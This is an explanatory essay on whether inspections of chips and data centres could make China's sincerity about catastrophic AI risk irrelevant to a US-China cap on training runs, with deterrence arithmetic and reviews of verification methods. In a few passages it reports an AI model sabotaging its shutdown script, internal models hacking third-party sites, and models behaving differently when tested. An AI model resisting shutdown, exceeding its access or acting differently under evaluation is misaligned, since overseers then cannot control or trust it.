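# Do Verifiable AI Agreements Make China's Sincerity About Catastrophic Risk Irrelevant?

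## The dispute and what "sincerity" means in it

Several research groups have proposed that the United States and China jointly limit the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which they think could cause mass harm. Such an agreement helps only if both sides keep it, and writers disagree about how much that depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Some hold that good inspection makes the leaders' beliefs irrelevant. Others reply that nobody can inspect AI well enough for that, so an agreement would be only as reliable as Beijing's intentions.

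A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, makes the question concrete by proposing a cap on training runs, the computations that produce AI models. During a run, chips process huge amounts of data, often for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), neither the United States nor China could carry out or permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need a report to a joint technical body and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The cap is strict, since by an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had by 2025 already trained about 30 models on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit.

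No such treaty exists, and so far the two governments have agreed only to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported that agreement in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the dialogue had begun by November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But suppose the two governments signed a treaty, and officials in Washington came to suspect that Beijing did not really fear the catastrophe the cap is meant to prevent and that Chinese diplomats talked about the danger for effect. If American inspectors could see inside every large Chinese data centre, should that suspicion matter?

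### The danger, the two states and the chips

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, through loss of human control, misuse or war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Barnett and Abeyta), the full paper behind MIRI's draft, gives much the same list. On misuse, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, raises the concern that advanced models will make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. Loss of control means that a system able to act on its own pursues something its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. War is a risk because a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may strike first. MIRI's draft itself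 would allow signatories, as a last resort, to conduct narrow military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

People still dispute how likely any of this is, but some of the evidence is recent and concrete. In July 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties' sites, the central episode in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter warning that capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to control them. Some people who oppose any agreement also take some of this evidence seriously. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in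 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

The United States and China matter most because they are the likeliest places for such a system to appear. *Geopolitics of AI*, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, puts both far ahead of every other country. The usual measure of the gap between them is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks the smuggling may be significant but doubts that it comes close to closing the gap. This imbalance gives China reasons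 other than fear of AI to want a treaty.

Limits usually apply to chips because inspectors can count them, and servers are much harder to copy or carry away than software. The supply chain is also narrow: Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the machines it uses come only from the Dutch company ASML. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that few companies have enough compute to matter, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. A declared site is a data centre or chip factory that a party has reported under an agreement and opened to checks. MIRI would set a very low threshold, requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to move into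 a monitored facility. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Verification means gathering evidence, through inspections, technical devices or intelligence, on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In the strong version of the claim that verification can substitute for Chinese concern, good verification makes it irrelevant whether the Chinese government believes the risk is serious. In the weak version, it makes that belief less important but still relevant.

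A U.S. official who accepts the strong form can stop trying to learn what the Politburo thinks and spend the money on sensors and inspectors instead. An official who accepts only the weak form will still want to know, because those views affect how large a safety margin to demand and which terms to leave out of the treaty.

Whether the strong form is true depends partly on what "good verification" means. A treaty partner cares about the detection probability, the chance of finding a violation early enough to respond. If "good" means that this chance is close to certainty and that the response always undoes the gain from cheating, then the strong form is nearly true by definition, at least about whether states keep the agreement. It becomes interesting only if people can build verification that good. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think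 that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons would meet severe political obstacles. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker.

Hardly anyone states the strong form explicitly in writing. Supporters, including companies and researchers working on verification, usually write that the parties do not need to trust each other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, says that both states could slow AI development "without having to naively trust one another". *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that Washington and Moscow kept a missile treaty without trust because they could check on each other.

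But someone can consider trust unnecessary and still insist on concern. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says that serious talks don't require mutual trust but that both sides must grasp how severe the danger is. This is close to the opposite of the strong form, because it makes Chinese concern essential to the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise calls for conversations between the two governments to work towards a shared understanding of risk.

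Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in China, states the weak form clearly in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong argues that a safety pledge without outside checks gives Washington little reassurance, "however sincere it may be", and proposes building technical machinery that reduces the need for trust rather than waiting for trust to come first. Dong also accepts that the machinery has limits, because governments will still argue about where to place the red lines and an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

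Another objection to the strong form would hold even if inspection were perfect. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken an observable rule, but cannot give the state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. If Friedman is right, what China wants matters even when Americans can see everything China does. It doesn't follow that China's concern about catastrophic risk matters, because a state can have other reasons to stay.

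### What people run together under "sincerity"

The everyday question "Is China sincere about AI risk?" covers at least five separate questions, which have different answers and depend on different kinds of evidence.

Concern is a government's actual belief that catastrophic AI risk is serious. Sincerity means that what the government says about the risk matches what it believes. A government that thinks the danger is remote and says so is sincere. One that is badly frightened but plays the danger down, perhaps to avoid looking weak in a negotiation, is concerned but insincere. Beijing is accused of being both insincere and unconcerned, that is, of professing concern it does not have.

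Even a sincere statement can mislead a listener about what the speaker fears. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists this speech first in its evidence. But the Center for American Progress cites a warning from the researcher Zilan Qian that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. An official might use the phrase to mean that a model escapes its developers, or that a technology spreads faster than regulators can follow. A cap on training runs is mainly meant to prevent the first, but an official who meant the second would still be sincere.

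A government can also have an interest in an agreement, meaning that it expects to be better off with the agreement than without it. Concern about the risks does not guarantee this interest. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger international one that exposes secret research and reduces the Party's power. A Jewish World Review columnist, writing in September 2026, sees Beijing's worry shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, and reports that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. On this view, the hard part is persuading officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back.

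Intent to comply is a government's plan to keep an agreement, whatever its reason. A signature is evidence of interest but much weaker evidence of intent, because a state that plans to cheat also has to sign. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes interest from intent. The character who supports a pause treats "China would not agree" and "China would agree and then secretly defect" as separate worries, and proposes mutual monitoring of data centres to address the second.

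The fifth item is Washington's confidence that Beijing is complying, which can be wrong in either direction. American officials might relax while a hidden data centre runs, or pull out over a violation that never happened. Verification acts most directly on this confidence, which need have little to do with anyone's beliefs. Under Plan A, a US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, the end result is American assurance about at least 98.5% of China's chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was also talking about conduct when, on 8 September 2026, he rejected a pause on the ground that "the Chinese won't pause". That prediction could be right or wrong whether or not China's leaders are terrified of AI.

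### Four governments that might sign

Concern and compliance come apart in both directions, so Washington could find any of four governments across the table.

Everybody hopes for a government that is concerned about catastrophic risk and complies, and its concern can be self-interested. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, which an AI causing chaos across the country would threaten. A leadership that saw things this way would keep to the cap because a breach could restart the race it feared.

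A government concerned about catastrophic risk may also cheat, however strong its concern. Beijing might believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, and also that an American company is secretly training past the cap. Chinese restraint would then do little to prevent the disaster, which could still come from America, and it would leave China far behind if the American system turned out to be controllable. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that one-sided compliance can put the compliant party at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce some risks.

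A government can also worry more about other countries' AI than its own. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably expects an uncontrollable model to come from an American company in a hurry, and believes its own companies are under control. If so, Beijing could sincerely want American training runs capped while seeing no great danger in quietly exceeding the cap itself.

A government with no concern about catastrophic risk may still comply. The pause supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* says that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America does because China is losing the race. Leaders who regard talk of human extinction as science fiction could still welcome a treaty that holds back the United States, which has most of the chips. But being behind is a weaker reason to comply than to sign, since a secret training run above the cap would help China catch up.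 To comply, such a government would also need to expect that inspectors would catch it cheating and that the United States would then resume development at full speed.

Dodge and Hochberg describe the unconcerned government that cheats. They write that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect American companies to obey a treaty because American courts enforce the law, while the Party will make sure Chinese companies don't. They also think that China knows it is behind, and that it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

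Someone in Washington listening to Xi's speech cannot tell which of these four governments he leads. A concerned leader would mean the words even if he planned to cheat, and an unconcerned one could say them too. Inspectors can find out whether training runs stay under the cap, which shows whether a government is complying but not what it believes. The strong form of the claim in effect assumes that verification can make both kinds of cheat comply. The frightened cheat needs reassurance, which depends on what Chinese inspectors can see in America. The cynical one needs to be deterred, which depends on what Americans can see in China.

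### Whose concern, and who is arguing

The discussion so far treats China as having one mind, but the people quoted in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements describe the risk differently. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition could produce a "gray rhino", a large and visible threat that everyone ignores. China's ambassador to the United Nations compared AI to a runaway horse. The scientist Yi Zeng told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has spoken of "existential risks". MIRI gathered these statements to show that Beijing is willing to engage, so they are not a representative sample. Even among these statements, only the scientists talk explicitly about extinction, while the officials talk about control and governance.

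Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Xi has also urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and finds human-level general AI less central to the thinking of China's leading developers. Ministries, local governments and companies may each see the matter differently. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of another treaty proposal, expects that treaty to struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. Friedman complains that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, oversimplifies the United States too, where Congress, the courts and private owners of data centres all have a say. For the decision to sign, only the concern of Xi and the few people around him counts. Keeping the cap may also depend on what the people who run the large data centres think.

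China hawks, such as Dodge and Hochberg, think China would exploit an AI agreement and that the United States should rely on its lead instead. Cooperation advocates, among them MIRI and the Center for American Progress, think a US-China agreement on AI risk is feasible and worth pursuing. The two camps share some premises. For example, Dodge and Hochberg start from the observation that China is behind, as does the pause supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue. The pause supporter therefore expects China to want a real pause, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to fake one.

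## The argument that verification can replace trust

A person can favour a treaty with China without believing that its leaders fear human extinction. One cynical argument from online debates about AI treaties starts with rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed in 2023. The rules would have made it harder to train large models, so Beijing apparently saw even near-term AI as a possible threat to stability. American models could threaten that stability too, so Beijing might gladly stop training big new models if Washington did the same, and Washington wouldn't need to know why. China wouldn't even have to do safety research, because the treaty is only meant to stop both countries from building the systems.

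Critics reply that China wants to lead in AI, and that a halt amounts to defeat for a country in second place. Such a country might sign an agreement and keep developing AI in secret. Advocates propose inspections to address this worry.

Dong makes this argument most clearly, objecting to calls for trust before cooperation that "the order is wrong". The Cold War superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely only on the other's good intentions. Dong wants mechanisms that make deception "harder and more costly", but these may not deter a government that wants something badly enough, so it would still help to know how badly it wants it.

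Dong and MIRI would also inspect different things. Dong would have outside testers check, before a model's release, whether it can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and cryptography would let outsiders confirm this without seeing the model's inner workings. These checks concern how models behave, while a cap on training runs concerns how much computing a country does, which leaves traces in chips and electricity use. Dong acknowledges that a model may behave differently under test, which therefore weakens the case for behavioural checks more than the case for a cap.

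The distrust is mutual. Dong complains that American institutions base the safety standards on American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy. Shared alarm has not removed this suspicion. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes scientists and policymakers from many countries nodding gravely in Shanghai as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. Dong calls their consensus only apparent.

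### Four premises

Written out, the argument that verification makes Chinese concern unnecessary has four premises:

1. If either state breaks the agreement, the other will probably find out.
2. It will find out early enough to do something about it.
3. Its response will leave the cheat worse off than if the cheat had complied.
4. Both states will accept the checks that all this requires.

If all four are true, a government that weighs the consequences of its actions will keep the agreement whether or not it fears a catastrophe.

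Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, combine the first two premises when they ask for "early and reliable warning signs". A warning is early if it comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage in AI, and reliable if a violation is very likely to trigger it. American planners used the same standard in 1946 when considering how to control atomic energy. Detection probability here means the chance of detecting a violation in time, so an inspector who always discovers secret training runs, but only a year after they finish, has a detection probability of zero.

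The list includes nothing about what a government believes about AI, which is the attraction of the argument. But the argument also claims that both states will accept the checks, and that may depend on their beliefs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends verification over "relying on goodwill" and then assumes substantial political will, meaning committed support from the key decision-makers. That is a fair assumption for a study of inspection techniques, but it doesn't explain where the will comes from. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state's willingness to admit intrusive inspectors could depend on how worried it is about advanced AI, and on which risks worry it most. But a government might also open its data centres solely because it wanted to slow America down.

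The claim that cheating leaves the cheater worse off also depends on beliefs, specifically what the cheater thought it would gain.

### Why sincerity would not be enough

Advocates have a good reason not to base a treaty on sincerity, even when the sincerity is real. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight. Wars are costly, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand. Fearon finds two main obstacles that stop rational leaders from reaching it.

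The first is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and they can gain by lying about them. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew their army was much better than Russia supposed. They could not announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A Chinese leader who really feared superintelligence would face a similar difficulty, because a leader who didn't fear it and only wanted America to slow down would give the same speeches.

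The other obstacle, the commitment problem, remains even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel, and both know this. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot when the other turns round. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible, but they don't help here because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

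Fearon also says that such a peace breaks down when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined cost of fighting. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time, so a side's chance of winning is 80 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second. If each side would give up 30% of the stakes to avoid the fight, the combined cost is 60%. No division of the stakes is then safe from a surprise attack, although some divisions would leave both sides better off than fighting.

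A shift in power can have the same effect. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. A state that expects its rival to build a much more powerful AI similarly fears what the rival will demand afterwards. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's obstacles to the race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems especially create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

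In the commitment problem, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. Even if Washington could read Xi's mind and see that he really feared a catastrophe, it would still have to ask what he would do if a secret project offered a decisive lead. So Fearon supports the advocates' claim that sincerity does not make an agreement safe. It doesn't follow that sincerity is irrelevant, since Fearon says that uncertainty about intentions surely matters too, as a separate cause of conflict. Verification helps Fearon's gunslingers only if each can see the other reach for his gun and still has time to draw.

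### How much detection it takes to deter a cheat

Simple arithmetic shows where concern enters. Suppose a government has signed and is now considering a secret training run above the cap. Let V be the value to it of staying in a working agreement, G its gain from a violation that nobody sees, L its loss if the other side catches it, and p the detection probability. If it cheats, it gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)G − pL. It does better by complying when V is larger than that, which rearranges to:

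p > (G − V) / (G + L)

With the invented values V = 20, G = 100 and L = 60, the threshold is 80/160, or 0.50, so inspectors who would catch a violation more than half the time are good enough. Only the ratios between the values matter, so the units are arbitrary.

Now suppose the leaders fear catastrophe. If they think the secret project has a 40% chance of producing something that ruins them, and they value ruin at zero, the expected gain falls from 100 to 60 and the threshold falls to 0.33. If they instead count ruin as a loss of 100, the expected gain is only 20, which is no more than they get by complying, so they would keep the cap even without inspectors. A government that expects a decisive and lasting advantage over its rival has a much larger G. The threshold is 0.83 if G is 400 and 0.98 if G is 4,000, and it approaches 1 as G grows.

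A frightened government can also be harder to deter if it doubts the other side. Suppose Beijing sees a one-in-four chance that America is secretly breaking the cap, and counts being left behind as a loss of 100. Staying in the agreement is then worth three-quarters of 20 minus a quarter of 100, which is −10. The threshold rises to 0.69 even though the inspection of China has not changed.

| Government | V | G | L | Detection probability needed |
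|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Fears that its own project would end in ruin | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Expects a decisive advantage | 20 | 400 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Suspects that the other side is cheating | −10 | 100 | 60 | 0.69 |

So concern affects how much verification an agreement needs. The strong claim, that good verification makes concern irrelevant, is true in this model when the detection probability exceeds the threshold of the most tempted government Washington might plausibly face. At a detection probability of 0.85, all four governments in the table comply, so Washington gains nothing by finding out which one it faces. At 0.6, two comply and two cheat, so it matters a great deal which one Washington faces. At 0.2, all four cheat, and moderate fear in Beijing again makes no difference to compliance.

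Other factors can substitute for concern about catastrophe. Doubling the loss from getting caught, from 60 to 120, lowers the threshold in the starting case to 0.36, nearly as far as the fear of ruin did. Faster detection can also shrink the gain from cheating, because the cheat has less time to build a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant devices that would check how people use AI chips, therefore compares agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. With checks in nearly real time, a defector might have only hours to do something decisive. The study adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, since leaving it then means giving up more security, which is a higher V in the terms used here.

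*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out a fuller version of this calculation. Two states, one of them six months behind, agree to pause the development of more capable AI, and each must decide whether to advance in secret. A state gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 in an open race. If a state is caught cheating in time, the open race resumes, so cheating is worse than keeping the pause when the chance of being caught in time is above (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

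Gan's payoffs rest on explicit assumptions about danger, so we can use them to calculate how leaders' concern about catastrophe affects the need for verification. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. If one state breaks out alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so the breakout is worth 80% of 5, minus a development cost of 0.8, which gives the 3.2. If leaders instead believe the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the breakout is worth only 2.7 to them, and the detection probability needed to deter it drops from 32% to about 12%.

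Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, not estimates, but they show that deterrence can work even when inspectors usually fail. At the 32% threshold, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. That rate is tolerable if Washington is right about what Beijing wants, but if it has underestimated the temptation, Beijing will attempt a breakout and will probably succeed.

### What Washington still has to believe

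An official in Washington does not know whether the Chinese government would cheat on an agreement. Let s be the probability that it would never cheat, for whatever reason, and assume that it will otherwise try. If p is the probability that a violation is detected in time, the probability of a violation that is not detected in time is (1 − s)(1 − p).

When inspection is weak (p = 0.3), raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the risk from 56% to 14%, a drop of 42 percentage points. When inspection is strong (p = 0.9), the same change cuts the risk from 8% to 2%, a drop of six points. Good verification therefore makes the other side's character less important in absolute terms, but the risk falls by a factor of four in both cases. The difference between 8% and 2% matters if the unseen violation might lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence.

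The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Many theories of international relations exclude this kind of trust because they assume that every state would exploit the other if it could and that only fear of punishment stops it. Kydd assumes that a state does not know whether its rival wants only security or wants to expand. Cooperation is worth the risk if the rival is likely enough to want only security, and the minimum probability required is the amount of trust the state needs.

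The strong claim about verification fits the theories without trust, in which fear of punishment alone is supposed to secure compliance. Kydd's approach gives a way to test it. If Washington will tolerate at most a 10% risk of an unseen violation, it needs s to be at least 1 − 0.1/(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. If it will tolerate only 1%, the 0.1 becomes 0.01.

| Detection probability | Trust needed to keep the risk at 10% | Trust needed to keep the risk at 1% |
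|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation, an official who accepts a 10% risk of undetected cheating can sign with a government certain to cheat if it gets the chance. A colleague who accepts only a 1% risk must be 90% sure that the same government never would. The two can therefore disagree about whether verification can replace trust, even if they read the same intelligence and agree on how good the inspectors are. The more catastrophic someone thinks a violation would be, the smaller the risk they should tolerate, so people who worry most about AI have the strongest reason to care about China's intentions. They may still sign if they think a race without any agreement would be worse.

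Evidence that Chinese leaders fear catastrophe should raise s only to a limited extent, because a government may cheat despite that fear or comply without it.

The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that every government capable of cheating will try, however good the inspectors are. The deterrence calculation implies that many won't. Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance that it is dealing with the government in the earlier table that fears ruin, a 50% chance that it is dealing with the starting case, and a 20% chance that it is dealing with the one expecting a decisive advantage. At a detection probability of 0.3, all of them cheat, and the risk of an undetected violation is 70%. At 0.4, the government that fears ruin complies, and the risk is 42%. At 0.6, only the one expecting a decisive advantage cheats, and the risk is 8%. Above 0.83, none of them cheats. In this calculation, better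 inspection reduces the risk by catching more violations and by discouraging attempts, but the second effect depends on having judged each government's temptations correctly.

### What the simple model leaves out

The probability of detection depends on where a violator cheats. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route where discovery is least likely, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, the formula should use about 30%. They allow for exceptions, since the weakest route may be too expensive to use, or a violator may spread small violations over several routes.

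Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about combining imperfect methods, so that one covers the gaps in another. This works when the methods can detect the same kind of violation. Three independent checks for hidden data centres, each with a 50% chance of finding any given one, would together find about 88% of them. If only one of the three can detect a violation, the other two don't improve the odds of catching it.

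Inspectors can also accuse an innocent state. Suppose that in the starting case a complying government has a 10% chance of suffering the punishment meant for cheats. Compliance is then worth less to it, and the detection probability needed to secure compliance rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A more sensitive alarm catches more violations but also misfires more often, so it may deter less than its designers expect. The model also treats a government as a single decision-maker that compares expected payoffs. A leader facing a domestic crisis may not decide that way, and a ministry or company may cheat without the leader's knowledge.

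Another omission is that verification can get harder as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, although neither side may use it to build more capable systems. If the weaker state started a secret project on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the stronger state. If it started after two years of perfect compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute. The visible gap between the countries would be the same, but inspectors would have less than half as long to find the project, so they would need to search more intensively and spend more.

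Each state will accept the cost of monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. With the costs Gan chose, the states reach that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These durations depend on counting a temporary lead as decisive. In the same scenario, the stronger state still reaches the most advanced level of AI first if it waits and resumes on schedule after three years. The weaker state would gain much less from breaking out if only finishing first mattered.

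Gan's model also shows that concern about catastrophe can make an agreement harder to enforce. A threat to restart the race deters cheating only if the state making it would rather race than keep waiting. At the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, the stronger state would rather keep waiting even after catching the other cheating. Its threat is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the cost of monitoring rules the agreement out again after 10.4 months. When Gan lowers the danger of a race to 28%, the threat is believable from the first day. But the two states then gain so little from the pause that, at the original monitoring cost, they almost immediately become unwilling to pay for inspectors.

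## What checks on declared chips and data centres can show

The argument's first premise is that a violation will probably be detected. This is easiest to defend when the suspected state declares its data centres and lets inspectors in. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors at such a site would have to confirm that the operator's account of what its chips did is true and that the reported work followed the rules. They would also have to confirm that the account is complete, so that no chip had time for unreported work. Checking whether the country has undeclared sites is a separate and harder problem.

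Checking a cap on training runs means accounting for chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips do, inspectors test the log, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The accuracy needed in records of chip use depends on the cap on training runs, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its peak, so a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would need about five years. A site with 10,000 of them would need less than three days, or 0.8% of a year's work, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of what its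 chips do to rule out such a run.

### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs almost no new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear weapons treaty and thinks it could begin almost immediately. The method requires access to the building and a reliable starting figure for the number of chips, which could come from the state's own declaration or from monitors at the factories that make them.

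Inspectors could also check a chip's location without entering the building. Servers in several places would send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough position. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. MIRI does not think the protections in today's chips would stop a well-funded attacker from extracting this key, so the method needs better tamper-proofing first.

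Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear facilities give the agency an itemised list of their material, and data centres could give an inspectorate a similar list of chips, servers and networking equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. That is a good reason not to expect such lists soon, but a treaty could create the body, as MIRI's draft would.

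However, inspectors can learn less from an inventory of chips than from one of uranium. An inspector who has measured how far a country has enriched its uranium knows a good deal about whether it could go into a bomb. But inspectors can't tell from a count of chips how they are being used, because the same chip can run a chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

### Telling training from ordinary use

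Under a cap on training, inspectors need to tell training from inference (running a finished model) without reading the operator's code or data, which the operator will want to keep secret. They could look at how much data passes between machines and how much electricity the chips draw.

In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and constantly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers, so the network between them carries heavy traffic. During inference, when copies answer users' questions, they don't need to communicate with one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines and inference sent about 10 kilobytes, roughly 100,000 times less. They found that a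 limit of 1 megabyte a second would let inference continue but would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Of the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. They also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. It cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but the monitor still flagged it.

Engineers could install a monitor like this in a few weeks, but the prototype runs as software on the operator's own machines. The operator therefore controls what it reports, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Rival states would need a version in hardware that inspectors control.

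It is also unclear how much of modern training a traffic limit would stop. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a limit may not be effective against this kind of training. The gap could be large, since in August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described one form of reinforcement learning as a key driver of recent AI progress.

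The startup Lucid Computing has a more modest aim in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes dividing a site into small groups of chips and throttling the links between them. An operator could still train a model there, but training one ten or more times the size of today's largest would cost too much to be worthwhile. That might be enough for a treaty about the next generation of models, but it would not show whether a site was staying under MIRI's much lower cap.

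Electricity use may be more revealing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier researchers had used software that learned from labelled examples of training and other work. That software classified 97% or 98% of ordinary cases correctly, but in one study it detected only 43% of training when the disguise was not among its examples. Kimpson instead built a monitor from recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag anything that looked different, so an inspector would not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

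This method's reliability depends on the baseline recording. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would know something was wrong. But an operator could corrupt the recording so that the monitor missed hidden training and raised no false alarms. Inspectors could partly guard against this by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm.

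Kimpson tested a single chip and a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts. Even a low rate of false alarms would burden inspectors at a large site. If each chip at a 10,000-chip site produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day.

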